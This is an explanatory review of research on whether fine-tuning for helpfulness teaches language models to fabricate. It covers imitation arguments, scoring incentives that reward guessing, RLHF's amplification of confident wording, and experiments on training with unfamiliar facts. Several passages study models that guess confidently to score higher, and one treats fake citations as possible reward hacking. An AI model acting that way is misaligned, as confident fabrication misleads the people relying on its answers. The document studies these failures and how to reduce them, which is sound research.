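# Does fine-tuning for helpfulness teach language models to fabricate?

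## How models are fine-tuned, and why people suspected it causes fabrication

A large language model writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of what it writes is plausible but false, and it presents this as fact. Most papers call this hallucination, though fabrication is a plainer word. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek's app gave a different title and dated the dissertation to 2005 at Harvard, and Meta's Llama gave a third title and dated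 it to 2007 at MIT. None of them got the title or the year right.

All of these models had gone through fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Since at least 2021, some researchers have suspected that this step teaches models to fabricate, because the example answers contain facts the model never learned and the people who grade answers may favor whatever sounds right. How much either concern matters depends on what the model is trained on at each stage.

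### What each stage trains on

One fact will do for all the stages: Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District, in Belize.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives a figure of 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, drawn from web pages, books, code and documents. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make the next token of each document more probable. A line of the data is a sentence that somebody wrote, such as "Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District." The result is a base model, which continues text but does not always answer a question. In Lambert's example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continued the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.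 Tülu 3, a fine-tuned version of that model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gets the model to stop and answer. People, or other models, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. A line of data is now a pair: the question "What is the capital of Toledo District?" and the answer "The capital is Punta Gorda." The objective is still next-token prediction. For a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimizes

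loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives high probability to every token of the example. No term in this formula depends on whether the model had the fact beforehand.

Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of single example answers. Each comparison contains a question, two answers (such as "It is Punta Gorda" and "It may be Belmopan"), and a label showing which one a rater preferred. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The estimated probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The language model then writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting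 too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods favor the answers raters prefer, so they favor true answers only as far as raters can recognize them.

Correctness-reward training, which papers often call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses no human raters. Each training example pairs a question with a reference answer, such as "Punta Gorda", and a program checks whether the model's final answer matches. Developers use it mostly for mathematics, where the final answer is easy to check, and for code, where they can run tests. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for factual questions in which a correct answer earns +1 and any other response earns −1. The −1 also applies to abstention,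 meaning "I don't know" or any other refusal to give a definite answer.

The balance between these stages has shifted. Lambert associates 2023 with simple SFT, 2024 with DPO's dominance in open models, 2025 with correctness rewards and much more complicated recipes, and 2026 with training for multi-step agents. The suspicion that fine-tuning causes fabrication dates from the SFT years, so a finding about SFT alone may describe a shrinking part of how developers build current models.

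### Helpfulness as a target

"Helpful" has a loose written definition in this field. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues say that a helpful assistant should clearly try to perform the task or answer the question, do so concisely, and ask for more details when it needs them. They list honesty separately, and say that an honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses as much uncertainty as its accuracy warrants.

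OpenAI adopted both criteria, along with harmlessness, for InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 whose training method much later work followed. In practice, the model was trained to produce the kind of answers the company's labelers wrote and preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that 40 contractors supplied demonstrations and rankings. The SFT data held about 13,000 prompts, the reward model's data 33,000 and the reinforcement learning data 31,000. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and researchers.

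When a model cannot answer a question, the honest response is to admit that it doesn't know, but a clear attempt at an answer looks helpful. Askell and colleagues warned early on that imitating a humble and honest expert is not enough, because the assistant has to be honest about its own level of knowledge, which differs from the expert's.

### The argument that imitation teaches fabrication

Leo Gao had worked out the general form of this problem in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning means training a system to imitate demonstrations, and SFT is a case of it. The demonstrator often has information that the model lacks. Call that hidden information h and the text the demonstrator writes x. The best the model can do is average over its own guesses about h:

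P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling text from this distribution amounts to picking an h at random from those guesses and then writing as though h were an observed fact. Suppose a model gives Belmopan a 60% chance of being the capital of Toledo District and Punta Gorda 40%. The demonstrator looked up the answer and stated it confidently. A model that imitates the demonstrator perfectly will sound just as confident, but six times in ten it will wrongly name Belmopan. Gao stressed that this failure is silent, because the wording doesn't show that the model is guessing. A demonstrator who knows less than the model causes the opposite problem, in which the model acts as if it knows less than it does.

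John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the point to chatbots in an April 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, released on the university's podcast as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the news site The Decoder, Schulman pictured the pretrained model as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph. If the graph holds the genre of Star Wars, training on the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to look up the fact and report it. If the graph has no entry for the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on a question about the film's name with the answer "Solo" teaches the model to output a title without a stored fact to support it. Both answers are true, so accurate training data can teach fabrication, and checking the data for errors does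 not prevent it.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg set out the argument at more length that same month (Goldberg 2023). When a training answer contains a fact the model doesn't know, the model might memorize that question and answer. This does no harm but achieves little, because developers want the model to handle questions outside the training set. Or the model might generalize, learning to produce answers of the right form whether or not it knows the facts. Training that generalizes better would therefore encourage more fabrication. Conversely, if the example answer is "I don't know" and the model does know the fact, imitating that answer trains it to withhold what it knows.

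Annotators cannot avoid the harmful cases, because they cannot tell which ones they are. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a Google base model, PaLM 2-S, factual questions many times with varied prompts. It always answered correctly that Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, it sometimes answered Belmopan and sometimes Punta Gorda. When asked where a place named Benedict is, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct Hubbard County. That last fact is unfamiliar to the model, in the sense that the model does not produce it however it is asked. The three questions look much the same to a person writing example answers.

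The same argument applies when the annotator is another model. In 2023 many groups were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's outputs, and Schulman predicted that these models would learn to fabricate more often because ChatGPT had facts that they lacked. Goldberg added that they would also copy ChatGPT's abstentions, including some on questions they could have answered.

Goldberg and Schulman both thought reinforcement learning was part of the solution. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and invented ones mostly score badly, so in the long run training should discourage invention. Goldberg noted that a model that never outputs "I don't know" can never be rewarded for it, so some SFT has to introduce the phrase first. Goldberg suggested a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstentions and a strongly negative one for errors, but warned that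 this is hard to get right. Schulman worried that in RLHF as OpenAI practiced it, raters cannot check every claim and end up approving "what's convincing, what sounds right". The reward model learns which of two answers people prefer but gets no good signal of how much more correct that answer is. On this view, preference optimization could also encourage fabrication.

Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", which is too strong. SFT certainly raises the probability of answers the model has no basis for, but how the model generalizes from this has to be tested. It might memorize those answers without changing how it responds to other questions. It might also respond to some internal signal of its own uncertainty, which Schulman believed models have, at least for simple questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining alone already produces models that fabricate, so fine-tuning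 might add to the problem or merely fail to remove it.

Some early evidence pointed the other way. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks where the answer should stay within a supplied text, such as summarization, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This rules out the claim that fine-tuning makes models invent more across the board, but it doesn't refute Goldberg, whose argument covers only questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues, who credit the idea to Gao, Schulman and Goldberg among others, still called it a conjecture when they ran a controlled test of it in 2024.

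### Three outcomes in ten questions

"Fine-tuning teaches models to fabricate" can mean at least three things, and researchers have measured all of them under the name of hallucination.

Factual forgetting occurs when a fine-tuned model wrongly answers a question it answered correctly before fine-tuning. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use "hallucination" only for this. Guessing beyond knowledge occurs when a model gives a wrong answer to a question it never could answer, although it could have abstained. The invented birthdays seem to be examples. Miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Askell and colleagues give the standard yardstick: a calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Knowledge and confidence can vary separately. Models give some wrong answers with high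 certainty, and some despite holding the right fact, so *HACK* (2025) sorts fabrications by whether the model holds the relevant fact and how certain it is.

The argument from imitation most directly predicts guessing, and it also predicts overconfidence. It predicts forgetting only if the habit of answering without recalling anything spreads to questions the model could have answered from memory.

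A model that can abstain needs two more measures. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For C correct answers and E errors on N questions, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as (C + E)/N and risk as E/(C + E). *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to classify.

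Suppose a model is asked ten questions. Before fine-tuning, it has the facts for questions 1 to 5 but not for 6 to 10. It gives every answer with the same confidence.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions 1–4 | right | right | none |
| Question 5 | right | wrong | factual forgetting |
| Question 6 | wrong | wrong | still guessing |
| Questions 7–10 | wrong | "I don't know" | guessing stops |
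| Stated confidence | 50% | 90% | higher |
| Answers that are right | 5 of 10 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | now overconfident |
| Coverage | 10 of 10 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | lower |
| Risk | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | lower |

Fine-tuning reduced fabrication overall, from five wrong answers to two, but it caused fabrication on questions 1 to 5, where there had been none. Someone who tested only those five questions would therefore see only the increase. Calibration also got worse, going from a perfect match between confidence and accuracy to a gap of 23 percentage points. The earlier match was not very useful, though, because a model that gives every answer 50% confidence doesn't indicate which half is wrong.

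Risk is easy to misread without coverage. If the fine-tuned model also withheld its correct answer to question 4, coverage would drop to 50% and risk would rise to 2 in 5, or 40%. If it withheld every answer, it would make no errors, and its risk would be undefined, as Terven and colleagues point out. A single score doesn't show how much a model withholds. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Counted over all questions, the first is wrong on only 0.05% and the second on 8%, but the first is also right on only 4.95%, compared with 72% for the second. Neither the error rates nor the accuracy rates show which model is better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident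 about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at the same coverage.

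## What theory predicts about guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces a model that fabricates even when every statement in its training data is true. They argue separately that fine-tuning doesn't remove this tendency because developers judge models by tests on which guessing raises the score. In April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature*. It devotes more space to the second argument and adds an experiment.

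### Why base models already fabricate

Pretraining optimizes a model to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that predicts well must make certain errors. Their proof compares generating true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites true documents from its training data, but both are bad at predicting new text.

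Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training data contain only valid ones. Now build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. Count a statement as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

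error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the chance that a statement the model generates is false.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half the test. They are equally likely within that half, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model classifies an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, and so generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the test. The model can also misclassify true statements. If these mistakes make up 10% of the test, then 20% of the training distribution lies below the cutoff, because true statements make up the other half of the test. A model that matches the training distribution will also put about 20% of its output below the cutoff. True statements below the cutoff make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, which is very little, so nearly all of that 20% is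 false.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The other correction, δ, is the gap between the share of the training distribution above the cutoff and the share of the model's output above it. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a weak measure of miscalibration, but it concerns the probabilities of texts, so it can be small regardless of how confident the model tells users it is. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the two shares differed, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would reduce the loss.

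The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls just below it. The model therefore classifies every date as invalid and gets half the test wrong. Leaving abstention aside, δ is zero and the bound is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

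### Facts that appear only once

How often a base model ends up in this position depends on how many facts are missing from its training data, which nobody can count directly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates this indirectly, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many are missing.

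Call that share s, and the number of training examples N. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, the later papers prove that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, base models should fabricate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This figure leaves out the correction terms. Before subtracting δ, the lower bound is about 18% with 100 million examples and only about 8% with one million. They also prove that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate of roughly s, so for large N the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach.

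Adding abstentions to the training data does not remove the floor. In this setup, each question has a fixed chance that a writer answers it instead of abstaining. A model fitted to those writers learns to answer about as often as they do, even when it has no basis for an answer. Gao reached much the same conclusion about imitation with a different argument. In the version of the theorem with prompts, the training examples are question-and-answer dialogues. This describes SFT better than it describes web pages, so SFT should carry the problem over from pretraining.

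In simulations reported in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns varied how much of the training set was new, and fabrication changed as the theory predicts. But the theorem doesn't explain some well-known cases. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though the title of a book or article usually appears in many places because authors publicize their work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also attribute miscounted letters to the model, which receives text as tokens rather than individual letters.

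The assumption of calibration matters less than the title of the 2023 paper suggests. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that any model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will, with high probability, fabricate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone cannot prevent this. Their result relies on two other assumptions from the 2023 framework, that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement more likely than another. The second assumption fits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rule can get an unseen sum right. The framework also leaves out prompts and counts a statement as true only if the source of the training data could have produced it.

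The theory supports the conclusion that base models already guess beyond their knowledge, so fine-tuning isn't needed to explain DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays. The theorem doesn't cover factual forgetting, because it concerns facts the model never learned. It also doesn't set a minimum rate of fabrication for fine-tuned models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate. Such a system has a large δ, because it no longer matches the distribution of human text. Fine-tuning can move a model in that direction, and the second argument is about why it often doesn't.

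### When guessing pays

Suppose a test or a training reward gives c points for a right answer, takes away w points for a wrong one, and gives a points for abstaining. A model whose best answer has probability p of being right expects cp − w(1 − p) points from giving it. That beats abstaining when

p > (a + w)/(c + w)

The right-hand side is the guessing threshold. Familiar scoring rules put it in very different places.

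| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Guessing pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| −1 for anything but a right answer | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| −1 for errors only | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Confidence target of 75% | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| Confidence target of 90% | 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

Under 0–1 grading, a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The reward that Zhang and colleagues used, the second in the table, also has a threshold of zero. A reward discourages guessing by scoring errors lower than abstentions.

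Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to answers that don't help the user solve the problem, while a fair answer that contains fabrications can get 5 or 6. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a fabrication.

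Their proposed remedy is an explicit confidence target. The instructions with each question tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). Putting w = t/(1 − t) into the formula gives

(t/(1 − t)) / (1 + t/(1 − t)) = t

so the stated target is the point at which guessing starts to pay. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2; the formula gives 3.) Giving a reward of t for abstaining and nothing for errors has the same effect, and the *Nature* version uses this form because it is easier to explain. It calls tests that state their scoring "open rubric" evaluations.

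Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and, formerly, the SAT. Kalai and colleagues go further, arguing that mainstream benchmarks should adopt such penalties and state them to the model. OpenAI's specification for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't set a threshold for how confident a model should be before answering. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model scores higher under one scoring rule and a bold one under another, and developers have no common standard to aim at. *I-CALM* (2026) applies the idea outside testing by stating payoffs in the prompts of a deployed model, without retraining it.

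The *Nature* paper's experiment shows how comparing accuracy can lead a developer to reject a fix that reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in a benchmark called SimpleQA. For the fix, each model generated two answers, compared them, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also removed some right answers. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, and Claude's from 37% to 34%. When each error lost a point, however, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.21 and Claude's from 0.07 to 0.14, so a developer who penalized errors would have adopted the fix. When the prompts stated the scoring, the fix helped every model at every penalty tested, though at zero penalty it was modified to choose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

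### How preference optimization amplifies a taste for confidence

Reward models create a different pressure because they score an answer's wording as well as its content. The mathematics of RLHF shows how large an effect even a small bias towards confident wording can have.

Suppose the SFT model words an answer confidently with probability q₀ and hedges otherwise, and that the reward model gives confident wording a bonus of Δ, all else being equal. RLHF chooses a new probability q that maximizes the average reward minus the penalty for drift, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the SFT model, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

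qΔ − β[q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × exp(Δ/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of confident wording by exp(Δ/β). With Δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the factor is e², about 7.4. If the SFT model words 20% of its answers confidently, the odds go from 0.25 to about 1.85, and the share rises to 65%. Halving β to 0.05 raises the share to 93%.

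The bonus in this example reflects only a slight preference. Under the formula σ(r(A) − r(B)), a difference of 0.2 means that raters choose the confident answer over the hedged one 55% of the time. This can still more than triple the share of confident answers, because the optimum depends on the ratio of the bonus to the penalty weight β, which is often small. DPO drops the separate reward model but has the same optimum, so it doesn't avoid the effect.

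*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that a reward favoring verbosity and confidence over accuracy shifts a model towards detailed fabrications. The derivation supports a narrower claim, that the bonus produces guessing when the alternative to a confident answer is "I don't know". If the choice is between "It is Belmopan" and "It may be Belmopan", the bonus makes the model overconfident but adds no wrong answers. The derivation also gives the endpoint of training for an assumed Δ, so measurements must establish whether reward models have this bias and how large it is.

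Raters also miss errors, which was Schulman's worry, and this lowers the guessing threshold. Suppose raters mean to give +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, but they catch only a share d of the errors and reward the rest as right. The expected reward for answering is then 1 − 2d(1 − p), and guessing pays when

p > 1 − 1/(2d)

If raters catch every error, the threshold is 50%, as intended. If they catch 80%, it drops to 37.5%. If they catch half, it drops to zero, and a rule meant to discourage guessing encourages it at any level of confidence. Automated graders also miss errors. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

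### Whether test scores shape training

Nothing so far shows that leaderboards change what a model learns. A benchmark score is measured after training, and the model receives no reward for it. Kalai and colleagues answer that developers still effectively optimize for the scores when they choose data sets, architectures and training methods. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how companies make decisions, and the theorems don't support or refute it.

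OpenAI's releases are some evidence against this. On SimpleQA, under ordinary scoring, its earlier model o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test, so it evidently doesn't base release decisions on factual benchmark accuracy alone.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes benchmark scoring from the reward used in training, and concludes that better scoring affects training only when a benchmark is also used as training data. The incentive argument applies most directly to correctness-reward training, because the reward there is often 0–1 grading. It applies less directly to RLHF, which uses human raters.

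Even with 0–1 rewards, the threshold shows when guessing raises the expected reward, but not by how much. The expected gain from a guess is p, the probability that it is right. For an obscure birthday, that is 1/365 of a point, so the model would almost never be rewarded for guessing, and training would have very little to reinforce. The pressure to guess is much greater on questions the model gets right 30% or 40% of the time. If 0–1 rewards make a model invent birthdays, it is probably because the model learns to always answer on questions like those and the habit spreads to questions it has almost no chance of getting right, though the theory doesn't predict whether this happens.

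### Whether a model can tell when it is guessing

A threshold is useful only to a model that has some estimate of p. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that language models have no such estimate. In their view, a transformer, the type of network behind these models, represents only statistical associations between tokens, so its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether the model knows the fact. It must always output something, and "I don't know" is just another pattern. If so, changing the incentives could alter the style of answers without teaching the model when to abstain. Their evidence is the Licensing Oracle, an external program they built that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. They report that it abstains with perfect precision.

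The oracle's success shows that an external check can work where the facts are recorded, but not that a model lacks an internal signal. "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other answer, such as "Punta Gorda", so the important question is whether the model produces it more often on questions it would get wrong.

GPT-5-mini tends to abstain on questions it would get wrong. When the prompt told it that only right answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it got 21.8% of the questions right and 76.7% wrong, and abstained on 1.5%. Compared with the run under ordinary scoring, it answered an additional 62% or so of the questions. Only about 9% of these extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. The two runs were separate, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap would not be this large if the model's abstentions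 had nothing to do with its knowledge. The instruction alone, with no further training, raised the model's error rate from 21% to 77%.

The four larger models did less well at respecting a threshold. They abstained more as the stated target rose, which again suggests that they had some estimate of p. But at targets of 75% and 90%, without the consistency check, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. So models have a usable signal of their own uncertainty, but either they estimate p too high or they don't fully act on the estimate. Better incentives could plausibly correct either fault, and researchers have since tried both rewards for abstention and scoring rules for stated confidence.

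### The size of the effect

Vempala, presenting the 2025 paper for Kalai and colleagues, called it "entirely theoretical". The paper argues that incentives favour guessing, but it doesn't estimate how many fabrications fine-tuning adds or leaves in place. A model may give the same wrong birthday because its training rewarded guessing, or because pretraining left it guessing and nothing in fine-tuning taught it to stop.

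In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) criticizes Kalai and colleagues for naming both missing knowledge and misplaced incentives as causes without separating them empirically. Naboulsi's own experiments have a similar problem. Fine-tuned models invented far more citations when prompts asked for sources. We would expect this if training rewarded answers that look well supported, but a model that had simply learned to follow instructions might do the same. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward causes fabrication would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

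## Experiments on training with unfamiliar facts: errors on what the model already knew

Theory doesn't settle whether SFT on unfamiliar facts damages what a model already knows. Most experiments follow a design that Gekhman and colleagues published in 2024. They fine-tuned the same base model, PaLM 2-S, on many question-and-answer sets of equal size, and varied the share of answers the model didn't already know.

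### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a data set of short questions made from entries in the Wikidata database, such as "Where was [person] born?" To find out which answers the model knew, Gekhman and colleagues asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more answers drawn with some randomness. That comes to 170 attempts per fact and more than 15 million in all. They used the results to sort the facts into four categories, a scheme they call SliCK.

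| Category | Most probable answer | Randomly drawn answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | any | 24% | who founded Science of Mind |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | any | 23% | the capital of Toledo District |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | 17% | Scott McGrew's job (journalist) |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% | where Benedict is |

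The facts labeled Unknown are the unfamiliar ones. After fine-tuning, the models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, which suggests that the label is nearly always correct.

Each training set had 6,142 examples covering 12 kinds of question. The test questions were of the same kinds but shared no subjects or answers with the training set, so the model had to answer them from what it learned in pretraining. Forgotten facts account for almost all of any drop in test accuracy. A third of the test questions are Unknown, and the model gets nearly all of these wrong whatever its training. Because it always gives an answer, the design can't detect a change in its willingness to guess.

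### Slow learning and late damage

The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than it learned to reproduce known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after five to ten epochs (passes through the training data). By then the model could reproduce most of the known training answers but few of the unfamiliar ones. Up to this point the unfamiliar examples were harmless, since accuracy was almost the same when Gekhman and colleagues removed them from the training set.

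They then trained for 50 epochs, long enough for the model to reproduce every training answer. Models trained on the sets with unfamiliar facts now did clearly worse than models trained on the same sets with those facts removed, and the gap grew with the share of unfamiliar facts. This comparison was needed because a set of fixed size with more unfamiliar facts has fewer known ones, so the decline might otherwise have come only from less useful practice.

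A linear regression describes the pattern across all the training sets and epochs:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and u is the same for unfamiliar facts. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

For a training set that is half known and half unfamiliar, the equation predicts an accuracy of about 40.6% (36.9 + 3.65) once the model reproduces all the known answers and none of the unfamiliar ones (k = 0.5, u = 0). If the model then learns the unfamiliar half too, predicted accuracy drops by 4.15 points (8.3 × 0.5) to 36.4%. In the actual experiment, accuracy was 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both predictions are about 2.4 points too low, but the predicted drop almost exactly matches the actual drop of 4.2 points.

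The four-point drop in the overall score hides much of the damage because the model couldn't answer a third of the questions to begin with. With the most extreme training set, which contained only unfamiliar facts, overall accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 epochs. On HighlyKnown questions alone, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, so the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had been most reliable on.

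Accuracy also dropped by up to 6 points on seven kinds of question that Gekhman and colleagues had kept out of the training set, such as "Who founded [company]?", compared with up to 14 points on the kinds the model trained on. They took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without drawing on its knowledge, much as Schulman and Goldberg had feared. Later experiments give reasons to doubt this interpretation.

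### Why the best-known facts are not the best training data

Gekhman and colleagues found that training only on MaybeKnown facts gave higher overall accuracy than training only on HighlyKnown facts (43.6% compared with 40.5%), even though the model knew the HighlyKnown facts better. The gain came mostly from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy rose from 60% to 70%, with almost no loss on HighlyKnown ones. A training set with the natural mix of all four categories did about as well as the MaybeKnown set at the best stopping point, but did worse with longer training.

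A plausible explanation is that a model has to be trained to retrieve facts it recalls unreliably, and training on facts it always gets right doesn't do this. Kaplan and colleagues found something similar in a much smaller model. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered about 15% to 17% of WeaklyKnown questions correctly. Training on only HighlyKnown facts cut this to 4% or 5%, while a mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts left it at about 14%. Training without unfamiliar facts can therefore still make a model forget some facts it recalls unreliably.

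Training on MaybeKnown facts can also make a model lose some of what it knew. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained Qwen2-7B only on MaybeKnown facts and then sorted its knowledge again. Of 34,426 facts that had been HighlyKnown, 3,192 (9%) had dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown. For Llama 3 8B, only 381 of 34,739 (1%) had. Some facts change category whenever the same model is tested twice, so fine-tuning did not cause every one of these losses. Qwen also gained much more than it lost, since more than half of its MaybeKnown facts became HighlyKnown.

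### Newer models, and how early the damage starts

The 2024 experiment used only PaLM 2-S. Kaplan and colleagues replicated it with the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5 and with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested them on other HighlyKnown facts, which measures forgetting more directly than overall accuracy does.

The smallest model's accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% in the first epoch or two as the model picked up the question format. It then fell by about 15 points, to 78%, as the model learned the unfamiliar facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unfamiliar facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The two larger models ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown facts, which the models knew less securely, dropping by about 21 points in the smallest model and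 by 18 to 19 in the others.

In both studies, the damage appeared after the model had learned the format, so a developer could avoid most of it by stopping training early. In two other experiments, the damage appeared much sooner.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model of 44 million parameters from scratch on synthetic biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new ones. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped only partly. When they fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared rarely in its earlier training, there was no such collapse, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. This again suggests that the unfamiliar facts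 cause the damage, rather than fine-tuning itself. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the model starts out overconfident about people it has not seen, and that its existing knowledge degrades over the many steps it takes to correct this.

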